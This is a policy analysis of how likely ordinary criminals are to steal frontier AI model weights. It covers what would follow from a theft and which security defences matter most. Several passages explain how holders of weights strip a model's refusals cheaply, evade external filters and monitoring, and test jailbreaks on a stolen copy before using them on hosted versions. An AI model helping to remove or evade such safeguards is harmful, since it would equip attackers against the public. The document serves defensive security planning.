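There is no public record of criminals stealing a finished frontier model, but this is only weak evidence for the low estimate, because four years without a known theft would not be surprising even in the high case. At 0.25 thefts a year, the chance of none in four years is 37%. If only half of all thefts became public, the chance of no known theft would be 61%.

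The record is better evidence against much higher rates. If criminals stole weights from the leading developers once a year on average, the chance of four years without a theft would be only about 2%. Even if half of the thefts stayed secret, the chance of hearing of none in that time would be about 14%. Yearly thefts are therefore unlikely, but the record doesn't show whether thefts happen once every four years or once every 10,000.

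There is slightly more evidence about smaller companies. The middle estimate implies six thefts in five years. The NovelAI leak is one known theft, although the thief may not have been after money, and the Fireworks break-in may be another. Either the middle estimate is too high or most thefts from smaller companies stay hidden. The estimate could be too high because there were fewer such companies five years ago. Thefts could stay hidden because a start-up whose storage service keeps no record of downloads may never learn that somebody copied its model.

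The high case, with 30 thefts a year, is harder to believe because it implies 150 thefts in five years, nearly all of them unnoticed or kept secret. Some of the thieves would probably have published the files or tried to extort the owners in public. The low case is probably too low if the NovelAI thief was an ordinary criminal, since it gives only about a 4% chance of even one theft in five years.

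### How AI changes the estimate

AI models have become much better at hacking, which could give a lone criminal some of the abilities that RAND attributed only to syndicates. The strongest evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. AISI had given the network strong protections and had not deliberately left a way in.

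The fictional company did sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

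RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 operation would pay for 59 attempts at $168 each. The models also did original security research and built or repaired their own tools. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that rating if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. RAND's score of 2 for a lone professional looking for a zero-day is therefore probably out of date for anyone with unrestricted use of such a model.

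Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on an AI developer. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or responded to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the software lacked recent patches.
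- A router with the wrong settings let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the machines that faced outwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

Other conditions may have made the test harder, since there were no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems to exploit. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the most relevant question for judging the risk from criminals.

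The test is mainly evidence about a thief's chance of reaching the weights. A model that can take over a separate research network could get a criminal past a barrier that would stop most people with a stolen login. But the test ended at administrative control, so the models did not have to get a second employee's approval or copy a terabyte of data past traffic limits. It therefore provides little evidence about the last step in the estimate.

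Real systems are still harder for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Can criminals use these models?

Ordinary criminals can't run GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did, because the public version has its safeguards on, even for someone using a stolen account. They would have to get round the safeguards or wait for an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in its cyber tests, and it has since found a narrower gap. If the older figure held, an open-weight match for GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about May and September 2027. A match could take longer, because AISI warned that its results did not predict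 whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

Frontier models will also have improved by then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, in human working time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at an 80% success rate, down from its previous estimate of eight months. Newer models have since exceeded both trends.

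Criminals already use less capable models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers used software built for authorised security tests, which directs AI agents through a break-in. They ran it on cheap open-weight models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers. However, the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked.

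The main effect so far therefore seems to be on the number of break-ins. One AI-assisted campaign collected more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days (Fadilpašić, 2026). That is an alarming pace for one campaign, but it adds little to the total supply of stolen logins. SpyCloud's figures imply that infostealers stole about 660 million credentials in 2025, or 18 million every ten days. Server logins may be more useful than most of those, which often open only personal accounts.

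AI is less likely to change whether an intruder wants the weights. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects attackers to work faster and on a larger scale, but not to change their goals much. But an AI agent that sorts through everything an intruder can open might recognise a folder of weights that the intruder would have ignored.

### What defenders gain

Companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. The Linux project, whose software runs most of the world's servers, patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

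The NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that attackers can use AI more freely, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). For example, a criminal doesn't care if his AI agent breaks something in the victim's network, while a company that lets an agent change its own live systems has to worry about the damage it could do.

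A patch also helps only after the company installs it, and many organisations are slow to do so. A leading developer can patch within days and use its own best models for defence, but a small host may do neither. AI could therefore leave the leading developers about as safe from criminals as before while making smaller companies easier to rob.

Suppose AI triples the number of break-ins at the leading developers and doubles the chance that an intruder reaches the weights. The middle estimate then rises sixfold, from 0.0135 to 0.081 thefts a year. If better monitoring also halves the chance of getting a copy out, the estimate falls to about 0.04, or one theft every 25 years. These multipliers are as speculative as the original inputs, but they show how moderate changes at several stages can multiply into a large one.

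### Are criminals or governments more likely to succeed?

People who worry most about ordinary criminals point out that criminals carry out far more break-ins than governments do. Many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can together pose a greater risk than a single skilled one. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

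People who worry most about governments reply that a state is much more likely to succeed when it tries, and would do more damage with the model afterwards. RAND's scores support the first claim. Leading state groups score at least as high as criminal syndicates on every method, and they can also use most of the methods that RAND considers out of reach for criminals. They are particularly good at finding less secure copies, scoring 5 compared with the syndicates' 3. RAND also estimated that the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level.

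In the middle case of the estimate for the leading developers, a criminal who breaks in has a 0.45% chance (0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3) of leaving with the weights. If a determined state operation had a 50% chance, it would result in as many expected thefts as 111 criminal break-ins. Governments would then match the criminals' expected 0.0135 thefts a year by attempting one such operation every 37 years across all ten companies. If their chance of success were 10%, they would need one attempt about every seven years.

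Criminals make far more attempts than governments overall, but most are against other companies, and few of the rest come close to reaching the weights. Criminals would be more likely than governments to steal a leading developer's weights only if the high estimate were right and governments tried less than once every two years. Governments almost certainly try more often than that, given how valuable they consider AI, so the number of criminal attempts is a weak reason to expect criminals to be the more likely thieves.

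For smaller companies, the balance of risk probably shifts from states towards criminals. A state has little reason to spend months stealing a model that is only slightly better than one it can download, but a criminal may come across the model while looking for access keys. States could still want some specialised models, such as one that a defence contractor has trained on secret data.

Hidden thefts make it harder to compare criminal and state attacks, and they probably distort the record of state attacks more. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Spies have reason to hide a theft from the victim, as do criminals who sell the weights privately, but criminals who demand a ransom or publish the files reveal it.

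## What would follow if criminals obtained a leading model's weights?

If criminals stole a leading model's weights, the harm would depend mostly on whether they published them. A gang that kept the model would have a capable hacking assistant that nobody else could monitor or switch off. If it published the files, other criminals and foreign governments could use it too. Free models would probably catch up in about half a year, at least at hacking, so the theft would mainly leave defenders less time to prepare. The developer could warn people and help them fix their systems, but it couldn't get the copies back.

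### Keeping, selling or publishing

| What the thief does | Who can use the model | Does the developer find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | One gang | Perhaps never |
| Sells it to one buyer | The buyer, and the thief if he keeps a copy | Perhaps never |
| Publishes it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Probably within days |

A state would probably keep a stolen model secret. Banerjee argues that publishing it would hurt the state diplomatically, because the world would know it had stolen from an American company. He also expects AI companies to tighten their security after a theft, so a state that wants to steal the next model has a reason to hide the first theft. Publishing would also give the model to the state's rivals.

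A criminal has less reason to care who else has the model. He may publish it after a failed extortion attempt, or sell a second copy after promising the first buyer exclusive use. Gangs are also bad at keeping secrets. In September 2022, the program that the LockBit gang used to build its ransomware leaked online, and other criminals were soon using it. LockBit blamed an angry developer. If five members of a gang each hold a copy of the weights, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 41%.

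The closest precedent is the theft of hacking tools from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the tools. It attracted few bids, and in April 2017 published a large batch for free. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of those tools to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack. Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers, who may have been working for a state themselves, but one might expect a criminal with stolen weights to act similarly, trying to sell them and then releasing them for free when the sale failed.

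A theft by a weak attacker can therefore end with every attacker holding the model. An intelligence service that had failed to break into the developer's systems could download the weights along with everyone else. This is a good reason to worry about criminals even if, like Banerjee, one believes that states would do more damage with a model.

### Safeguards outside the weights

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, filters and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model. These safeguards aren't in the stolen files, so a thief doesn't have to defeat them.

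According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Anthropic's Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. If those safeguards are all filters outside the model, a criminal who stole Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos. If Anthropic trained some of them into the weights, he would have to remove those first.

Safeguards outside the model can also improve after its release. Anthropic invites security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards so that it can close gaps in the version it hosts. A stolen copy would not get these fixes, so a trick that worked on the model on the day of the theft would keep working on the copy.

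A stolen model would keep one safeguard, its training to refuse harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. They might still work on a stolen Claude, because its protection in these tests may have come partly from filters outside the model.

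### Removing the refusals

Someone who holds the weights can also remove most of the model's refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer and did little damage to their other abilities. The researchers found the same pattern in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

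An ordinary criminal could afford this. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, well within the $10,000 budget that RAND assigns to a lone professional. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 then complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many are probably variants of the same few models, and their users may have harmless reasons for wanting them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says it just turns a model into "an answering machine". But with so many available, removing safeguards evidently doesn't require rare expertise. A thief who lacked the skill could publish the weights and wait for someone else to do it.

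A thief might not need to remove the model's refusals. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse, so an earlier checkpoint may refuse very little. But removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it never had. If the developer kept detailed material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, the thief would have to find that material and train the model on it.

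### How far behind are open-weight models?

GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking in the autumn of 2026. Its developer, Z.ai, held back the weights for two weeks in August to strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The table compares GLM-5.3 with two of Anthropic's restricted models, Mythos Preview, announced in April, and the newer Mythos 5. An exploit is a working attack that uses a particular flaw.

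| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| Full takeover of open-source programs | 4% of tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| Finding flaws in code | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| Turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
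| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview and was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The best closed models have since moved further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened test network in every run. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. Because the two models took different tests, these results don't give a precise measure of the gap between them.

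Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. The newest figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI made similar comparisons, as did CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

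| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |

The true lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

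If the lag is six to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in about May or June 2027. But the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every eight months, the tasks would be only 1.8 times as long.

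The gap in biology is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The best closed models have improved a lot since then, but so have open ones. In August 2025, OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, and it still did worse than o3, a closed model released four months earlier. That comparison is now old and covers only one open model, so it can't reliably show how far open models lag behind closed ones in late 2026.

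Few ordinary criminals want a biological weapon, so the biological information a stolen model could provide would matter mainly if the thief sold or published the weights. A terrorist who obtained them would still need materials and laboratory skill, but one successful attack could do more harm than all the extra hacking that resulted from the theft.

### How much harm would a theft add?

Criminals can already use free open-weight models, so a theft adds only the harm they could not have done with those. That extra harm shrinks as open-weight models improve, and mostly ends when one matches the stolen model. The next table shows how long the thief's advantage would last if he needed a month to get the model working.

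| When the thief copies the weights | If open models are 7 months behind | If they are 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 8 months | 5 months |
| On the day of release | 6 months | 3 months |
| Three months after release | 3 months | None |

Suppose a gang could use the stolen model for five serious break-ins a month that no free model would have made possible. If it stole the weights on release day and open models were seven months behind, it would carry out 35 extra break-ins. If it published the weights and 40 gangs used them at the same rate, the total would be 1,400. With a four-month lag, the totals would be 20 and 800. These inputs are guesses, and the larger totals are probably too high because the gangs would compete for victims and a public leak would put defenders on alert. Even so, the number of people who get the model could easily matter more than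 a few months' difference in the lag.

These totals also leave out rare disasters, a single one of which could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary break-ins. In June 2017, the NotPetya attack used the same leaked NSA tool as WannaCry and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

An early theft would do the most harm by taking away defenders' head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before criminals had anything similar, and Fasano and colleagues say they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If a gang had published the model's weights in its first week, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

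The release of GLM-5.3 is a partial test of what would happen if criminals published a leading model's weights. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, although they work for a company that sells closed models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since reported more attacks using open-weight models, but mostly against familiar weaknesses.

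### What limits a criminal with the weights

Hardware limits how much a gang can do with a stolen model. One suitable server costs almost $1,000 a day to rent and can run only a limited number of hacking agents at once. Many criminals would find a smaller free model better value. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with about $85 for the closed models whose performance they roughly matched.

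Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher who set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects privately run models to help criminals with many parts of their work, for example by letting one person manage a team of hacking agents. The gang would still have to choose victims, collect payments, avoid arrest and keep the stolen model running.

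A stolen model also loses its advantage over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, a stolen frontier model that needs a $1,000-a-day server will be no better a year later than one that runs on a gaming PC. Meanwhile, defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws that the stolen model would have found. But an old model could remain useful for years against organisations that are slow to install the fixes.

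### What the developer can still do

The developer's first task is to find out which copy leaked, which a forensic watermark could reveal. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark and could still read all of it after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. But they used about 800 times as much text to repair a heavily compressed model, so a watermark might not survive in a copy that the thief had compressed to get it out. A watermark is also useless until the developer obtains the stolen weights, which may never happen if the thief keeps them.

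The developer can ask websites to remove published copies. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but another version without safeguards from the same uploader remained on the site. Websites would probably act faster and more thoroughly if a leading developer reported stolen weights. However, Meta sent takedown requests after LLaMA leaked in 2023, and the files kept circulating. Takedowns deter casual users, who often lack the hardware to run a large model anyway.

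Helping other organisations fix their systems would probably prevent more harm. The developer has the same model as the thief, so it can look for the flaws the thief is most likely to find and warn the companies whose software contains them. It could also give defenders early access to a newer model. Software makers would then have to deliver the fixes quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

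People disagree about how much this would help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

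A stolen copy lasts as long as anyone keeps the files, unlike the swap of a model hosted by Prime Intellect, which ended after 53 hours. The developer's own service may also become less safe. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text designed to defeat open models' safeguards, using full access to their weights, often worked on closed models too. A thief could test attacks privately on the stolen copy and then use the successful ones against the developer's hosted version, so the developer might have to replace that model sooner than planned.

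### Commercial and political effects

Past leaks did little visible damage to the companies whose models were taken. Mistral raised €600 million within five months of the Miqu leak, and NovelAI went on selling subscriptions. Customers pay for a reliable service and regular new models, and a legitimate competitor can't openly sell a stolen model. But neither leak involved a leading closed model. A developer whose leading model was stolen might have to delay releases while it rebuilt its security, and its business customers would wonder whether the thief had also taken their data.

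Politicians would probably demand answers. After the LLaMA leak, two American senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how it had happened, even though that model was much less dangerous than today's. A theft could build support for compulsory security standards. It could also persuade governments that restricting closed models is pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that it is, because open models are catching up. According to The Next Web, the American government's voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. A stolen model that thousands of people had downloaded would be open in practice, even if the government had reviewed it as a closed one.

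A mistaken accusation could also do harm. Many officials would suspect a foreign government first, and establishing who carried out an intrusion can take months. If the thief were an ordinary criminal, the victim's government might impose sanctions on a country that had no part in the theft before anyone found out.

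## Which defences matter most against this kind of attacker?

The most useful defences against ordinary criminals are hardware security keys, a short list of people who can reach the weights, fast patching and tight limits on what suppliers can open. They cost far less than the facilities a company would need to keep out a leading intelligence service. Protection at that level around every copy of the weights would also stop nearly all criminals, but it could take years to build, and in the meantime a supplier's forgotten access key could still open the company's model storage.

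Any ranking of defences involves judgement. The experts RAND consulted agreed more about which measures each security level needs than about which of those measures matter most.

### What RAND lists for the first three levels

RAND describes SL2, the security level meant to stop most lone professionals, as mainly "implementing the fundamentals and latest industry best practices, comprehensively across the board". It warns above all against "blind spots", and gives email security, password rules and multifactor authentication as examples of measures a company must enforce everywhere.

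| Area | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Multifactor authentication for sensitive accounts, usually by text message or app | Hardware keys for any action that touches the weights, with a new check each time or after about a minute | No permanent access; staff have to renew their permissions |
| Permissions | A few standard roles, each with as little access as possible | The security team tracks who can open what and removes unneeded access | At most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 have direct access on an isolated network and 20 can make copies |
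| Patching | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Seven days for staff devices, 21 for live systems | Two days and seven days for critical fixes |
| Staff | Security training for new employees | Regular training, fake phishing messages, no personal use of work devices | Background checks, with further screening every six months for people who have access |
| Suppliers | A check on the reputation of important software | The security team reviews every new supplier | Suppliers that could reach sensitive material match the company's own security, and no outside service can reach the weights |

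Even SL1 requires more than most organisations manage, since the typical one in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using. SL2 would stop most of the criminal methods considered here. But it doesn't cover insiders, so a company worried about stolen logins also needs the SL3 limits on access, even if it doesn't expect to face a well-funded gang.

### Does preparing for states also stop criminals?

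On paper, defending against states also protects against criminals, because each of RAND's levels includes all the controls from the levels below. The best argument for this is that some defences against states work however the intruder got in. At SL4, for example, hardware limits the data leaving a protected site to about 5% of the weights' size per year, so copying a whole model would take about 20 years, whether the thief was a spy or a gang that had tricked the help desk. States also use phishing and known flaws, so a company defending against states has to deal with those methods anyway.

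The best argument against it is that companies can work on the higher levels without finishing the lower ones. RAND itself says that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company might build a data centre secure against eavesdropping by spies while a researcher keeps a checkpoint on a laptop. Thiergart mentioned this habit in 2025, and SL2 forbids it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* also described insiders' warnings that AI developers struggled with basic security. Developers have probably improved since then, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

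Plans for the highest security level show how the gap could arise. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for stopping top-priority state operations. It concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange, and says that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. A company that read only the draft could easily overlook those controls. The draft also mainly protects models above a capability threshold that the company chooses, so a small specialised model or a customer's adaptation could be left with weaker security.

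For the next few years, the second argument is more convincing. No company has announced that it has reached SL4 for every copy of its weights, and criminals look for the least protected copy. RAND recommends that companies bring one level's controls to maturity before spending heavily on the next, except on slow projects that have to start early. That order makes sense against both criminals and states, because states will also use an easy way in.

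### How well do stronger logins work?

Multifactor authentication has the best evidence of any defence here. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied business accounts at Microsoft, where they worked. They estimated that between April and September 2022, attackers took over about 1% of accounts without a second factor and 0.008% of accounts with one. That is a reduction of 99.2%, although companies that switch on multifactor authentication may also be more careful in other ways.

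A better test of a second factor is an attacker who already has the password. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts protected by a second factor where attackers had tried a leaked password, and the second factor stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Authentication apps failed about 1% of the time and text messages 1.66%.

A failure rate of 1.44% is low for one account but less reassuring for a whole company. According to SpyCloud, larger organisations in Verizon's data had a median of 20 credential leaks a year. If attackers tried 20 leaked passwords, each with an independent 1.44% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 25%.

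Determined attackers also succeed more often than these averages suggest. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, codes sent by text message stopped every automated attack and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. An attacker can set up a fake login page, ask the victim for the code and type it into the real site within seconds.

A hardware security key, a small device that an employee plugs in or taps, prevents this trick. It creates a separate secret for each website and uses that secret to sign a random number the site sends at each sign-in. The browser gives the key the web address it is really visiting, so a lookalike page can't get a signature that works on the genuine site, even if the employee doesn't notice that the page is fake.

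Meyer and colleagues did not measure hardware keys separately, but Google reported that nobody in its study who used only keys fell for targeted phishing. A 2022 phishing campaign offers a rough comparison. Employees at Twilio and Cloudflare, which provide internet services, received text messages linking to fake login pages. The attackers reached customer data at Twilio. At Cloudflare, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't sign in without the employees' keys.

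### Getting round a security key

The easiest way for an attacker to get past a hardware key may be to have it replaced. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) gives hardware keys and smart cards its highest security score, but many services also let users recover an account by weaker means, such as the help desk, which is often the route at a company.

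The cleaning-products company Clorox alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, reset a caller's password and multifactor authentication without checking who he was. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at $380 million, and Cognizant denied responsibility. A company can reduce this risk by calling the employee back on a known number or asking a manager to confirm the request. It could also make anyone with a replacement key wait a few days before accessing the weights, which would give the real employee time to object.

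Infostealers get round the key by copying the session token after the employee has signed in. Under RAND's rule for SL2, every action on the weights needs another touch of the key, so a stolen token is of little use there. Most companies couldn't require a touch for every email, so they need other protection for ordinary systems.

One option is to bind the token to a device. The browser creates a secret inside a security chip in the computer, and the website regularly checks that the secret is still there. A token copied to a criminal's computer soon stops working, because the secret can't be copied out of the chip. Google began offering this to some business customers of its Chrome browser in 2025. There is much less public evidence on its effect than for multifactor authentication, and it works only on sites that support it. An intruder who controls the employee's computer can also keep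 using the session from there.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage because a token that expires after an hour will usually be worthless before an infostealer's operator has sorted and sold it. But they do little against a thief who acts immediately. In 2023, the security team Unit 42 described criminals who found Amazon keys on GitHub and began using them within five minutes.

### Permissions, patches and warnings

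If few employees can open the weights, most stolen logins won't give a criminal access to them. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 200 of whom can open the files. A criminal who buys one employee's login at random has a 10% chance of getting access. If the company cuts the list to 20 people, his chance falls to 1%. Some experts told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

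Limiting access to a few people helps less against an attacker who can find out who they are. In 2022, an intruder targeted one of only four engineers at the password manager LastPass who had access to the keys to its backups. RAND notes that the attack used a flaw in media software on the engineer's personal computer, more than two years after a fix was available. The intruder then recorded the engineer's master password as the engineer typed it. Installing the fix promptly or requiring staff to use only company computers for such work could have stopped the attack at that point.

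Fast patching closes flaws that many criminals already know how to use. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which was still exploiting flaws from 2010 to 2012 several years later. But the 21-day deadline RAND set in 2024 now looks too long for a live internet-facing system, because Epoch AI has since found that an open-weight model can turn some security fixes into working attacks before users install them. Patching also doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid login or uses a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, so a company still needs barriers behind its outer systems.

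Companies can also pay a security firm to look for their employees' logins in infostealer logs and on criminal forums. When the firm finds one, the company should reset the password, cancel every open session and check whether anyone has already used the login. Companies often have time to do this, since half of the ransomware victims with a recorded leak were attacked more than 95 days after it.

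Monitoring for leaks is a useful warning system but a poor main defence, because it misses private sales and listings that don't name the victim. The number of leaks a monitoring firm finds also doesn't show how many attacks it prevents. A small host with a limited budget should buy hardware keys first.

### Limiting what suppliers can do

A company can protect its own logins well and still lose its weights through a supplier. David draws four lessons from the Fireworks break-ins: limit what each supplier's key can do and where it works, send as little data as possible, know where secrets are stored, and practise cutting a supplier off.

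A key limited by purpose opens only the files needed for one job. But those files may contain other credentials, which is how one key led to the tampered extension at Cursor (Rojas, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, 2026). A company should therefore check what is in a folder before sharing it, as well as what the key allows.

A key limited by network works only from the supplier's own addresses. This stops a criminal who has copied the key to his own computer, but not one who is working inside the supplier's systems. Alerts for unusual volumes or unfamiliar files might catch such an intruder.

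Sending less data reduces the damage when other controls fail. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that most of the stolen Notion transcripts could not be linked to a user. Similarly, a developer can give testers and contractors access to a model through an interface instead of sending them the weights, but a host needs a copy to run the model. Confidential computing could protect that copy if both companies support it.

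Cutting off a supplier quickly requires a list of every key it holds. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a start-up that monitors AI systems for its customers. In May 2026, Braintrust told customers to replace keys they had stored with it. A customer without a list of its keys would have had to search for them while the attackers might already be using them.

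Some suppliers are also much easier to drop than others. OpenAI removed Mixpanel, a web analytics service, from its products after a breach at Mixpanel. A developer can do without analytics for a while, but if it drops the only company that hosts its model, its customers lose access to the model. A second host on standby would make dropping the first easier, but it would also create another copy of the weights to protect.

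The supplier's own suppliers also need attention, since Greig reports that the second intrusion at Fireworks came through a cloud company. CIS recommends writing security practices into supplier contracts, enforcing multifactor authentication, and removing inactive accounts. A developer could require its host to demand the same of any company that stores or runs the model.

### What state-level protection costs

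Most defences against criminals are cheap by the standards of a large AI developer. If hardware keys cost $50 each, a company with 5,000 employees could give each of them two for $500,000. Help-desk time and replacing old software could cost more than the keys, but the company could start within weeks.

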